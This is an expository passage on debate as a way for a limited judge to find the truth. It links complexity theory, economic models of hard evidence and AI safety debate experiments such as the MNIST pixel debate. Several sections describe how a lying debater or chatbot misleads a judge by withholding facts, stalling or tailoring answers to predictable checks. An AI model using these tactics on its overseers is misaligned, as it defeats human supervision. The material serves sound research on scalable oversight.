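### Why many private rounds give exactly EXP

The upper limit comes from game theory. A refereed game can be drawn as a tree that branches at every coin toss, question and answer. The judge has polynomial time, so each path through the tree has polynomial length and the whole tree has at most exponentially many points. But a party has far more strategies than the tree has points, because a strategy must specify an answer to every question the party might be asked. A party who may be asked any one of 20 yes-or-no questions has 2²⁰, or about a million, strategies. With exponentially many possible questions, listing all the strategies would take longer than exponential time.

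Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo avoided this problem in 1992. In the example with 20 questions, a party who answers at random can describe his behavior with 20 probabilities, one for each question, instead of one for each of the million plans. In longer games, the numbers are the probabilities of giving particular sequences of answers, and there are no more of these sequences than points in the tree. The best strategy is then the solution to a *linear program*, a problem of maximizing a sum subject to constraints on other sums, which computers can solve in time polynomial in its size. Since the tree is exponentially large, the calculation takes exponential time. The method requires each party to remember everything he has heard and said.

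Feige and Kilian proved the other half, that a polynomial-time judge with private questions can decide any problem in EXP. An exponential-time computation can be written as a table with one row per step, each recording the entire contents of memory. Public halving fails because the middle row may be exponentially long and so impossible to read out. The judge needs a short question whose answer depends on the whole row.

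Feige and Kilian used a form of *arithmetization*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had developed for proofs by a single party. It replaces a row of the table with a polynomial. For example, a row with entries 3 and 5 becomes the line 3 + 2x, which equals 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. A false row with entries 3 and 6 becomes 3 + 3x. The lines meet only at x = 0, so if the judge asks for the value at x = 7, an honest party says 17 and a party defending the false row says 24. Polynomials for longer rows can meet at more points, but if the judge picks a point at random from a large enough range, two different rows will almost certainly give different values.

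A liar could pass this test if he knew which point the judge would check. If he expected x = 7, he could claim that the row was 10 and 11, since the line 10 + x also equals 17 at that point. A party who knows which question is coming, or what his opponent has already been asked, can tailor a false story to pass the check. The judge therefore asks her questions in private and reveals her random choices only as she needs them, so a liar has to keep his story consistent without knowing which parts she will compare. An honest party can still answer easily, because he calculates the true table and reads his answers from it.

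Kiwi, Lund and colleagues (1995), in *Alternation in Interaction*, use the same idea in a simpler protocol, though for a slightly different game. The yes-party claims that two witnesses, questioned separately, could satisfy a judge who asks each of them one question. The yes-party could fit his answers to each other if the judge asked him both questions, so she picks one at random and asks him how that witness would answer. She then asks the no-party how the yes-party would have answered each question. If the claim is true, the no-party has to misreport at least one answer to make it look false, and since he does not know which question the yes-party was asked, she catches him at least half the time. If the claim is false, the no-party reports the yes-party's answers, and they usually fail the judge's test.

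This works only if the no-party knows the yes-party's strategy. With that advantage, the game can settle questions whose yes answers have witnesses of exponential length, a class called NEXP that contains EXP and is probably larger. In an ordinary refereed game, neither party knows the other's strategy. Kiwi and colleagues also studied a smaller version, in which the judge tosses few coins and the answers have a fixed length. It settles exactly the questions in NP if the parties' strategies are fixed in advance, but only the questions that can be answered in polynomial time if the parties may choose their answers at random, because knowing an opponent's strategy is then less useful.

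The result for EXP may be hard to transfer to AI debate. Arithmetization requires writing every step of the computation as a formula, which is impossible if some steps query an oracle that stands for a person's judgment. According to *RG*, refereed games stay within EXP whatever oracle is available to everyone, but the entry gives the equality with EXP only for games without an oracle. Irving and colleagues' theorem about public debate avoids this limitation because it treats the judge as a black box.

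Extra rounds also reduce how much the judge must read when the computation is of ordinary size, as Kol and Raz showed for a client who hires two competing cloud services. With r rounds, the total length of the messages is about d^(1/r), multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the computation. Here d is the computation's depth, the length of its longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before it. For a depth of a million, d^(1/r) is a million with one round, 1,000 with two and 100 with three.

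### Opposed parties who hold documents

In economics, an article also called *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. Milgrom and Roberts found that a judge who knows which facts matter and what the parties want may not need competition, because she can be skeptical of a single party, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's earlier papers. If she lacks this knowledge or sophistication, competition does not generally make up for it, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

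Suppose a building contract has a price of $100,000. The contractor dug an extra trench worth $20,000 but left a wall unfinished, which reduces the value of the work by $30,000. The correct award is therefore $90,000. Each side has photographs that prove both facts. The judge is naive. She awards the amount implied by the photographs she is shown, without considering that either side might be withholding others.

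If only the contractor speaks, he shows the judge the trench and gets $120,000. Adding a subcontractor who will receive a share of the award doesn't help, because he also wants it to be high. If the client also speaks, he shows her the wall, and the award falls to $90,000. Either opponent can secure this figure by showing both photographs, since the judge will then have seen everything, so the contractor never has to accept less and the client never has to pay more. This argument requires only that each side hold all the evidence and that the judge decide correctly once she has seen it, however the facts combine.

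Milgrom and Roberts's model resembles a refereed game, in which the party who is right can also secure the correct verdict whatever his opponent does. Their parties can withhold evidence but cannot forge it, whereas the parties in a refereed game can say anything and the judge has to catch their lies. Milgrom and Roberts's judge reaches the right decision once she has all the evidence. The judge in a refereed game has all the information from the start but too little computing time to work out the answer. She could not check every relevant argument either, since a formula with 100 variables would require her to look at about 10³⁰ combinations. Her judgment depends on the opponent choosing which small part of the argument she should check, whereas in Milgrom and Roberts's model the opponent adds whatever the other party left out.

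Opposition can also fail to help the judge when the parties have to pay to disclose evidence. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, under some conditions, a party who expects his rivals to disclose more will disclose less, and the judge can be worse off with more parties.

### A debate that gains nothing from more rounds

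In the refereed game, going from one private round to many changes the class of problems the judge can decide from PSPACE to EXP. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) describes a judge who gains nothing from extra rounds. She has to choose between two speakers, an expert who knows the answer to some question and a quack who knows nothing. Each speaker wants to be chosen, and both know which of them is the expert. The paper's main application is training AI chatbots, where a person compares two answers and rewards the better one. The expert stands for a chatbot with access to the relevant data, and the quack for one that has to make something up.

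In the basic model, the answer is a number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. The judge has a private estimate that may be off by up to ε. If ε is 0.6 and her estimate is 0.1, she knows that the answer lies between −0.5 and 0.7. If the speakers then report 0.3 and −0.8, she can tell that the second speaker is the quack. If they report 0.3 and −0.4, both reports are possible and equally likely to be the expert's.

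In the best equilibrium for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a number at random from the whole range. If the judge always broke ties with a fair coin, the quack would prefer numbers near the middle, which are more often compatible with the judge's estimate. The judge prevents this by tending to choose the more extreme of two plausible reports. She picks the wrong speaker with probability ε/2 − ε²/6, which is 24 percent when ε is 0.6 and about 5 percent when ε is 0.1, so knowing more about the subject greatly reduces her errors.

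Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other form of debate would do better, even if the judge could commit in advance to a rule for deciding. Their proof treats the judge and the quack as opponents in a zero-sum game, but the result is easiest to understand in terms of imitation. Before a debate of any length, the quack can draw a number at random and then say whatever an expert would say if that number were the answer. If one speaker argues like an expert for 0.3 and the other like an expert for −0.4, the judge would hear the same conversation if their roles were reversed. She can tell them apart only if her own estimate rules out one of the numbers, and otherwise she has to guess, however long the debate lasts.

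The same trick would fail in a refereed game. Suppose a party who is wrong about the input x argues just as an honest party would about a different input, x′, for which his answer is right. His claims are consistent with one another, but they describe x′, and the judge can read x. Round by round, her questions lead from a conclusion she cannot compute back to the input, where she can see that his claim is false. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, the unknown number corresponds to the input, but the judge sees only a noisy estimate of it, so further questions cannot lead her back to something she can check directly.

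The limit on computing time matters just as much. Hörner and Onuchic's judge has unlimited time, and each report she hears is a complete answer, so she has no long chain of reasoning to break into steps. Extra rounds help a judge who has the facts but not the time to work through them. Hörner and Onuchic do not themselves compare the two kinds of game.

Hörner and Onuchic show that when ε is below 1/4, the judge does worse in every truth-telling equilibrium if the speakers take turns and the second hears the first one's report. This is probably because a quack who speaks second can report a number close to the expert's. Private questions prevent this kind of tailoring in a refereed game.

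Their result also depends on the judge having to choose one of the speakers. Because both speakers know who the expert is, a judge who could commit to a rule for rejecting both of them would be able to identify him every time. Hörner and Onuchic leave open what would happen if there were several subjects, or if the speakers' levels of expertise were not linked. For linked levels of expertise, they suggest future research on letting the speakers question each other, which might help because what an expert knows better than the judge may be exactly what the other speaker doesn't know.

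## Debates in which the judge sees only a few facts

In Hörner and Onuchic's model, an expert faces a quack who knows nothing. In other models, both parties know all the relevant facts and can prove each one, but the judge can take in only a few. Heckett and Conitzer describe a politician who plans to consult two economists, each of whom knows about every recent minimum wage increase in every region. An economist arguing for one side could tell only the truth while citing only the increases that support that side. The judge must decide what to conclude from true facts selected by people with a stake in the outcome.

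### Five reports and time for two

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked how a judge should run a debate when time is short. In one example, an expert has written five reports, one for each weekday, on which of two television channels, A or B, is better that day. The judge wants to pick the channel that most of the reports favor. Parties A and B each have all five reports, but the judge has time to see only two.

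In the formal model, each of the five reports is equally likely to favor either channel, independently of the others, so there are 32 equally likely cases. A party cannot forge a report and may show only reports that favor his own channel. A *persuasion rule* specifies which reports win the debate for each party, and the best rule gives the wrong verdict in the fewest cases. A judge who saw no reports would be wrong in 16 of the 32 cases. If she could see three, she could avoid every error by asking A for three reports in his favor and ruling for him only if he produced them.

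Suppose only A speaks and he shows two reports. If the judge accepted any two favorable reports, she would be wrong in the ten cases where exactly two favor A. She does better by requiring either two favorable reports from Monday to Wednesday or both from Thursday and Friday. If three reports favor A, at least two of them are in the same group, so he never loses a case he should win. He wins wrongly only when exactly two reports favor him and both are in the same group, which happens in four cases. No other rule for a single speaker does better.

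If the parties instead show one report each at the same time, the judge makes at least five mistakes on average. Under one rule that achieves this minimum, B wins if his day is next to A's, counting Friday as next to Monday. Suppose Monday and Tuesday favor A and the other days favor B. B wins with Friday against Monday and with Wednesday against Tuesday, but he has to guess which day A will show. The verdict is a coin toss, as it is in nine other cases.

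When A speaks first and B replies, B no longer has to guess. The following rule makes only three mistakes.

| Party A opens with | Party B wins if, and only if, he replies with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

A wins wrongly when only Monday and Tuesday favor him, because B then has no answer to Monday. He also wins wrongly when only Wednesday and Thursday favor him. He loses wrongly when only Monday, Wednesday and Friday favor him, because B can answer each of them.

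Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the judge makes at least three mistakes under any rule of this kind. An opening wins for A only if the opening day and every day that would answer it are in his favor. A rule therefore gives him at most five winning sets of days, one for each opening day, such as Monday and Tuesday, or Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday. He ought to win in all ten cases where exactly three reports favor him. A winning set of three days lets him win only one of those cases. A winning set of two days lets him win three, but it also lets him win when only those two days favor him. With two sets of two days and three sets of three, he wins at most nine of the ten cases, so the judge makes at least one mistake against him and two in his favor. Other combinations do no better. With a single two-day set, for example, she makes at least four mistakes.

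### Why a reply depends on what it answers

All five reports are equally informative, yet in the table Wednesday is a winning reply to Tuesday but not to Monday. Monday is not a winning reply to Wednesday either, so A wins if he opens with one of the two and B replies with the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule breaks the principle that, of any two arguments, the same one should win whichever comes first. A best rule contains at most eight winning replies, but there are ten pairs of days, so in some pairs neither day is a winning reply to the other.

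In a later expository note, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein ask whether the judge would still want to follow the rule in the table after hearing both parties. She would if the parties play as follows. A opens with the first day that B cannot answer, or with his first favorable day if B can answer them all. B gives his first winning reply, or shows his first favorable day if he has no winning reply.

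Suppose B answers Monday's report with Wednesday's. The judge can infer that Tuesday favors A, because otherwise B would have shown Tuesday's report. Two days then favor A and one favors B, so A is right unless Thursday and Friday both favor B, and the probability that A is right is 3/4. If B answers with Tuesday's report instead, five cases remain possible, and A is right in one of them. The judge learns from the report B withholds as well as the one B shows, and the same inference from silence drives unraveling.

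In another equilibrium of the same game, which the note calls particularly natural, A shows the first day that favors him and B shows the next day that favors B. The judge assumes that any day a party skipped favors the other side, counts the days for each side, and gives ties to A. She makes seven mistakes this way, so a judge gains by announcing the better rule in advance.

Students at Tel Aviv University also seemed to hold skipped arguments against a speaker. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 of them how to answer Tuesday's report, 69 percent preferred Wednesday's to Thursday's. They asked 38 others to answer evidence that education had declined in Bangkok with evidence of a rise in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, though the debate was about capital cities in general and distance was irrelevant. When the first city was Amsterdam, 78 percent of 62 students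 chose Brussels. The surveys were small, and Glazer and Rubinstein call for more experiments. The answers fit the idea that people treat a distant reply as an admission, but they do not show that anyone uses the best rule, under which Friday would be as good an answer to Tuesday as Wednesday.

Real judges probably could not use that rule because it is hard to put into words. If the judge can only distinguish Far East cities from the others, the best debate rule requires B to answer a Far East city with the other Far East city, and any other city with another from outside the region. This rule leads to seven mistakes. A judge with the same limited vocabulary does better by hearing only A and asking him for two cities from the same group, which leads to four.

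### Debates about features of the world

A similar model appeared in AI safety without reference to the economists' work. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, asked when the kind of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed would produce true answers. Their simplest model is the *feature debate*. The world consists of an endless list of features, w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. The question is the value of some function f of these features, also between 0 and 1.

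Both parties know every feature. They give their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time, and a random draw decides who argues first. They then take turns until each has revealed N features. The judge knows how likely each possible world was at the start and updates correctly on what she sees. Her final estimate, f̂, is the average of f over the worlds that fit the revealed features. Party 1 receives

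|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,

and party 2 receives the negative of this, so each wants the estimate to end up closer to his own answer. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of the analysis. If a party misreported a feature, his opponent could point it out, and the judge could check that one feature and penalize him.

They also assume that the judge treats the revealed features as if nobody had chosen them. Grossman's buyers and the judge with the five reports, by contrast, ask why a party showed one thing and not another.

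If the party who wants a high estimate speaks first and both argue perfectly, the estimate comes out as

max over i₁, min over i₂, …, max over i₂ₙ₋₁, min over i₂ₙ of f̂,

where each i is the feature revealed on that turn. The alternation matches the "there is" and "for every" of a public refereed game, but here perfect play leads only to an estimate. Reversing the order of speaking gives a second value, at least as high as the first. The parties do best to choose answers between the two values, and the largest possible error is the distance from the truth to whichever value is farther away.

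When the answer depends on N features or fewer, both values equal the truth, because either party alone can reveal everything relevant. Milgrom and Roberts used the same argument for the contractor and client who both hold photographs. But Kovařík and Carey prove that if the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as large as 1, the maximum.

### How a short debate misleads the judge

Suppose a shipment passes inspection only if all five of its crates are undamaged. Each crate has an independent 1/2 chance of being undamaged, and in fact all five are. Each party may open two crates in front of the judge. The party arguing that the shipment passes opens two of the five. The opponent opens two crates from a different shipment, because opening any of the other three would only help the first party. Three crates remain closed, so the judge puts the chance that the shipment passes at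 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. Both parties can foresee this, so both answer 1/8 at the start, although they know that the right answer is 1. This is an example of what Kovařík and Carey call an unfair question, in which one side needs to reveal more facts than the other.

A judge who considered the opponent's motives would reach the right verdict. He wanted the shipment to fail, and a single damaged crate would have proved his case, so she can infer from his not opening one that there isn't one. If she announced that the shipment passes unless somebody opens a damaged crate, she would be correct every time. The judge in the feature debate errs because she treats the opened crates as a random sample.

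Some questions cannot be partly answered from a few facts. For example, the judge may have to say whether the number of damaged crates is odd. If she thinks each crate is equally likely to be damaged or intact, independently of the others, her estimate stays at 1/2 until she has seen the last one. If she expects damage to be rare, she will be confident throughout the debate but will change her mind every time a party opens a damaged crate.

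A dishonest party can also stall. Kovařík and Carey construct pairs of features that work like an objection and its rebuttal. When the dishonest party reveals the first, the judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest party has to use a turn revealing the second to restore it. If an objection takes several facts to rebut, the honest party needs several turns.

Debates work better when each fact is independent evidence about the answer. Suppose a buyer starts with even odds that a used car is reliable. A new engine multiplies the odds in the car's favor by 8, and each of four failed repairs divides them by 3. Together, the facts give odds of 8 to 81, or a 9 percent chance that the car is reliable. If the seller and a rival dealer each show one fact, the odds are 8 to 3, and the buyer thinks the car is 73 percent likely to be reliable. The seller then has no more good facts, so the buyer's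 estimate falls to 47 percent after two rounds and reaches the correct 9 percent after four.

In these debates the order of speaking makes no difference, and neither party can do better than to show his strongest facts. If they also show them strongest first, the buyer can work out how wrong she might be. After one round she knows that no remaining fact against the car divides the odds by more than 3. If she also knows that only five facts matter, then three remain, and the true odds can be no worse than 8 to 3 divided by 3 three times. That gives 8 to 81, which in this example are the true odds.

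The error can also be small when some features matter much less than others. Suppose each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer half as much as the one before it. Kovařík and Carey show that the error after N rounds is then at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down and L measures how much the answer can vary. For L = 1, the error is at most 1/8 after nine rounds and about 1/1,000 after 100.

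They also suggest a warning sign. If swapping the order of speaking changes the parties' rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth, because the two values at the ends of the range are then far apart and at least one must be wrong. A small change doesn't show that the debate is accurate, though. In the example with the crates, the order makes no difference and the error is still 7/8.

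### Pixels shown to a classifier

Feature debates simplify an experiment that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018. They wanted AI systems to debate in ordinary language, but the dialogue systems of the time were too weak. Most AI systems were also still worse than people at the tasks in question, which left little chance to test whether a judge could supervise a system more capable than herself. The researchers therefore gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for better reasoning.

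The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, white on black. Both debaters saw the image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel of the digit at a time until the judge had four or six. The judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognize digits from the same number of randomly chosen digit pixels. A search program with full access to the judge, rather than a trained debater, picked each move after trying out 10,000 continuations.

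The game had two versions. In the stricter one, the liar had to name a digit at the start, and the judge compared only the two claimed digits. The liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them succeeded. In the looser version, the liar won whenever the judge's first choice among all ten digits was wrong, so he could switch digits during the game.

| How the judge received the pixels | Correct with 4 pixels | Correct with 6 pixels |
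|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate in which the lie may change | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate in which the liar names a digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The last row gives the main result, but it overstates how much the choice of pixels helps, because the judge had only two digits to compare instead of ten. In the looser version, she chose among all ten digits, as she did with random pixels, and debate still raised accuracy by 15 percentage points with six pixels. The figures also come from nearly perfect play by a search program, so they are weak evidence of how trained debaters would perform.

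Speaking second was an advantage in both versions. With six pixels, the honest debater did 14 points better speaking second when the liar did not have to commit, and only 3 points better when the liar did. The version that depended more on the order was also less accurate, which fits the warning sign Kovařík and Carey published a year later.

In economists' terms, the image is the type t, and M(t) is the set of pixels that belong to the writing. A debater could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them, so each pixel was hard evidence. The judge had enough computing power to name the digit, since a similar network could easily have done so from the whole image.

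The evidence structure also explains which lies succeeded. They were concentrated on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues explain that an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rules allowed only white pixels, so the debater, like Lipman's man with $20, could prove what was there but not what was missing.

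A skeptical judge might have asked why the debater arguing for a 9 never showed the stroke that closes the loop. The judge here was a network trained only on random pixels, so it could not treat the omission as evidence. Irving and colleagues deliberately kept the judge fixed, because training it alongside the debaters would have required the right answers during the game, and debate is supposed to work without them.

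Later experiments with language models kept much of this arrangement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews several experiments in which the debaters could draw on a passage that the judge could not see. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), language models argue over detective stories and may interpret the facts but not invent new ones.

### Claims that one fact can refute

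In all three models, a party can do little but reveal facts. The judge can learn far more from the same few facts if the parties may also make claims without proving them. Glazer and Rubinstein note that she could ask A to name three days in his favor and rule for him unless B shows that one of them favors B. This procedure never gives a wrong verdict, and she sees at most one report. They exclude it because they want to study how the parties answer each other's arguments.

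Irving and colleagues built a website for a game in which two people debate whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge cannot see the photograph, and each debater may reveal only one pixel. If one debater makes a false claim about a pixel's color, the other can reveal that pixel and win, so a debater who doesn't challenge a claim effectively accepts it. In informal play, the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie once people knew how to play, but they left formal experiments for later.

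Kovařík and Carey see such claims as critical to the success of debate, because a party who commits himself early has to keep his later statements consistent. Claims would also help the judge who has to say whether the number of damaged crates is odd. One party could state the condition of every crate, and if he described one wrongly, his opponent would only have to open that crate to show it.

The judge can read and count all the claims about five crates, but with a million crates the parties would have to summarize, and she would again face the problem of checking their reasoning. None of the three models includes that problem. The judge with the reports only applies a short table, the judge in a feature debate averages over every possible world without effort, and the neural network gives its scores at once.

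## Conditions on evidence and arguments that break into parts

The judge with five reports made mistakes because a party with three favorable reports had time to show only two of them. Economists have worked out which properties of the evidence make such a limit harmful. AI debate has a similar limit because the judge can read only a small part of a long argument.

### When one message proves everything

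Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate the problem with four types of musician. Type c knows only classical music, type b knows only blues, type a knows both, and type n knows neither. Each has time to play only one piece. Playing a sonata proves that the musician is type c or a, and playing a blues piece proves that he is type b or a. Type a can therefore prove that he knows classical music or that he knows blues, but not that he knows both.

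Evidence is *normal* if no type is in type a's position. In symbols, every type t has a message m* in M(t) such that, for every type t′,

m* ∈ M(t′) if and only if M(t) ⊆ M(t′).

A type can send m* only if he can also send all of t's other messages, so sending m* proves as much as sending every message t has.

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, introduced the same condition under the name *full reports condition*. They stated it in terms of the sets of types that each type can prove. If E(t) is the collection of sets that type t can prove, the intersection of those sets must also belong to E(t). The condition fails for type a, who can prove {a, b} and {a, c} but not their intersection, {a}.

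Evidence is always normal if a party may show any combination of his documents, because he can show all of them. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, point out that it can be normal even when he may not show every combination. Suppose that anyone who has paid a bill has a receipt and a canceled check, and anyone who has not paid has neither. Either document proves as much as both, so the evidence is normal even if the judge has time to see only one.

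Bull and Watson also show that if the evidence is normal, a type can identify himself in the same way for every decision, by stating his type and sending m*. Without normality, the right message can depend on what the judge is deciding. If she wants to hire anyone who plays classical music, type a must play the sonata, because type b would also get the job if blues were enough. If she wants to hire anyone who plays blues, type a must play blues.

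### When follow-up questions help

A judge may do better by questioning a party who cannot show all his evidence. *Persuasion and dynamic communication* (Sher 2014) compares two ways for a judge to hear a single party who can show only one message. In both, she announces her rule in advance. In *static persuasion*, he shows a message and she accepts or rejects his request. In *dynamic persuasion*, he first claims to be a certain type. She then asks for one of the messages that this type could send, possibly chosen at random, and accepts only if he produces it.

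To adapt one of Sher's examples, suppose a shipment has three crates, each equally likely to be damaged or intact, and the judge wants to accept it only if the number of damaged crates is even. The seller always wants her to accept and can open one crate. Her best static rule is to accept if he opens an intact one. He can do this unless all three are damaged, so she wrongly accepts when exactly one is damaged. This happens in three of the eight equally likely cases.

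Under the best dynamic rule, the seller describes all three crates and the judge picks one at random for him to open. A seller with an even number of damaged crates can tell the truth and always pass. A seller with an odd number has to misdescribe at least one crate to pass, and the judge picks a misdescribed crate at least a third of the time, so he gets away with the lie at most two thirds of the time. Half of all shipments have an odd number of damaged crates, so the judge's error rate falls from 3/8 to 1/3.

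The same method helps the judge with five reports. She can let party A name three days that favor him and then ask to see the reports for two of them, chosen at random. He always passes if the claim is true. If only two days favor him, which happens in 10 of the 32 cases, he passes one time in three. She therefore makes an average of 3⅓ mistakes, compared with four under the best rule without questions.

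The questions have to be unpredictable. If the seller knew that the judge would choose the second crate, he would describe it truthfully and lie about another. Sher proves more generally that a judge gains nothing from a question that the party can predict, because she could have demanded the answer at the start. Follow-up questions therefore help only when she benefits from choosing them at random.

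Sher also identifies a property of the evidence that makes random questions unnecessary, which he calls *foresight*. Let A be the set of types the judge wants to accept and R the set she wants to reject. Evidence allows foresight if every type x in A has a message mₓ such that, for every type y in R,

if mₓ ∈ M(y), then M(x) ⊆ M(y).

The message mₓ is the hardest of x's messages to fake, because any unwanted type who can send it can also send all of x's other messages. The judge would always ask x for this message, and x can foresee that. Sher proves that under this condition the best static rule does as well as the best dynamic one.

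Foresight is a weaker condition than normality because it depends on what the judge wants to know. The musicians' evidence is not normal, but it allows foresight if she wants to hire anyone who plays classical music, because no unwanted musician can play the sonata. It does not allow foresight if she wants to hire only musicians who play both styles, because some unwanted musicians can play the sonata and others can play blues.

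Random requests do not help her there either, because asking for each style half the time only averages the mistakes she would make by always asking for one of them. They worked in the earlier example with documents A and B, which has the same structure, because the judge could also fine a party who failed to produce the right document.

### Passing for somebody else

In 1986 Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied a model in which a party declares his type, and type t can claim only the types in a set M(t). Suppose loan applicants have low, medium or high incomes, and each can exaggerate by at most one step. Then M(low) = {low, medium}, M(medium) = {medium, high} and M(high) = {high}. The lender wants to lend only to applicants with medium or high incomes, and every applicant wants a loan.

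A lender who wants to lend only to applicants with medium or high incomes can do this by lending to everyone who claims a high income. Medium-income applicants will make that claim, and low-income applicants can't. But the rule works only because medium-income applicants lie. If she lent to people who claimed a medium income, low-income applicants would claim one too. So no rule gives the right loans and also makes it best for every applicant to tell the truth. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, works through an example of Green and Laffont's with this structure.

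Economists normally assume that they can ignore rules that work through lies. The *revelation principle* is the result that whatever a judge can achieve with any rule, she can also achieve with one under which every type tells the truth. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, identified the evidence structures for which it holds. These structures satisfy the *nested range condition*, which is that for all types t and t′,

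if t′ ∈ M(t), then M(t′) ⊆ M(t).

Under this condition, anyone who can pass for t′ can also make every claim that t′ can make. The loan applicants violate it because a low earner can pass for a medium earner, and a medium earner can pass for a high earner, but a low earner can't pass for a high earner.

Bull and Watson show that normal evidence leads to the nested range condition. Suppose a person claims to be t′ by sending the message m* that proves everything t′ could prove. Then anyone who can claim to be t′ has all of t′'s evidence, including whatever t′ would need to claim to be a third type. Strausz thinks the nested range condition arises naturally in many practical settings, while Singh and Wittman (2001) suggest that it may be too restrictive.

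Strausz also shows that the revelation principle still holds if the judge's rule can specify both the outcome and the evidence that the party must present. In the loan example, each applicant states his income, and lying is as easy as telling the truth. The lender then tells him which papers to bring. She asks anyone who reports a medium income for the papers of someone with a high income. Applicants with medium incomes can produce those papers, so they can admit their true income and still get the loan. This works only if she can insist on particular papers or punish people for bringing the wrong ones. Bull and Watson instead assume that the party chooses which evidence to present and that no rule can take this choice from him.

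### An opponent who can disprove one figure

A party who can prove very little may still be useful to the judge if he has an opponent. Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example adapted from Lipman and Seppi. Two lawyers know the amount of damage, d, that lawyer 2's client has done to lawyer 1's client. Lawyer 1 wants the judge to settle on a large figure and lawyer 2 wants a small one. Only lawyer 2 has documents. For every wrong figure d′ he has one that proves that the damage is not d′, and nothing else. In symbols,

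M(d) = {"not d′" : d′ ≠ d}.

The defendant may show only one document, so the evidence is far from normal. If he alone addressed the judge, he would show whichever document led to the lowest award. Every defendant except the one who lacked that document would do the same, so the judge would learn almost nothing.

Now suppose lawyer 1 names a figure first. Lawyer 2 then shows one document and names his own figure. The judge accepts lawyer 1's figure unless the document disproves it, in which case she accepts lawyer 2's. Suppose the true damage is $40,000. If lawyer 1 claims $70,000, lawyer 2 disproves it and claims zero. If lawyer 1 claims $40,000, lawyer 2 has no document that disproves it. Lawyer 1 therefore does best to tell the truth. The judge does not need to know which lawyer wants a high figure, or even what figures are possible.

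The evidence in this example has the property of *refutability*. For every true state d and every false claim d′, there is a message m such that

m ∈ M(d) and m ∉ M(d′).

In words, whatever false claim a party makes, his opponent has some message that could not exist if the claim were true. Lipman and Seppi studied what evidence a judge needs to reach the right conclusion when she knows very little about the parties' preferences and strategies. They found that surprisingly little evidence is enough if she knows the parties want opposite things.

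The opponent must hear the claim before he chooses his evidence. Suppose a foundation gives grants to pianists who play classical or blues but not both. An applicant says which style he plays, and an opponent who owns recordings of him has time to play only one of them. If the applicant plays both styles, the opponent can answer "only classical" with a blues recording and "only blues" with a classical one. If they presented their cases at the same time, the opponent would not know which recording to bring.

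Bull and Watson prove, for an example with this structure, that no rule gives the right outcome in every case if the parties act simultaneously, but that some rule does if one party can reply to the other. They also prove that simultaneous presentation is enough if the evidence is normal, since each party can then prove everything it is able to prove at once.

### Arguments as trees

In AI debate, a party usually wins by breaking a large claim into smaller ones. Researchers draw the result as a *tree*. The main claim is at the top, and each claim has a few *sub-claims* below it. A *combining rule* states how the sub-claims settle the claim above them. At the bottom are *leaves*, which are claims that the judge can check herself. Under the simplest combining rule, a claim c with sub-claims c₁, …, cₖ is true if all of its sub-claims are true. It follows that

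if c is false, then at least one of c₁, …, cₖ is false.

Other rules allow for a few false sub-claims, which is useful when some steps are unreliable.

Suppose the judge must decide the sum of the numbers 3, 5, 2, 6, 4, 7, 1 and 9. The correct answer is 37, but a party claims 40. The party must state the sums of the first four and the last four numbers, and the opponent chooses which sum to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed half until they reach a single number.

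| Disputed claim | The party's split | True sums | The opponent disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight numbers sum to 40 | 16 + 24 | 16 and 21 | The last four |
| The last four sum to 24 | 11 + 13 | 11 and 10 | The last two |
| The last two sum to 13 | 1 + 12 | 1 and 9 | The last number |

After three choices, the party is committed to the last number being 12. The judge looks it up, finds a 9 and rejects the claim of 40. She has read one number from the list and checked three additions: 16 + 24, 11 + 13 and 1 + 12. For a list of a million numbers, she would read one number and check about 20 additions.

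The additions matter because they are the combining rule. If the party had split 40 into the true sums, 16 and 21, the opponent would have had no false sub-claim to dispute, but the judge would have seen that 16 and 21 add up to 37. If the party had split 40 into 17 and 23, both halves would have been false, and the opponent could have won by disputing either one.

If a party correctly claims 37, his opponent's choices cannot defeat him. He gives the true sum at every split, so every branch ends in a number that matches the list.

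### Comparing trees with evidence

Economists' conditions on evidence have rough counterparts in these trees, although the comparison is not a result from either literature. Refutability has the closest counterpart. The lawyer has a document against every false figure, and the opponent in the debate over the sum has a false sub-claim to dispute in every false claim. Both reply after hearing the claim, so each needs only a reply to that particular claim.

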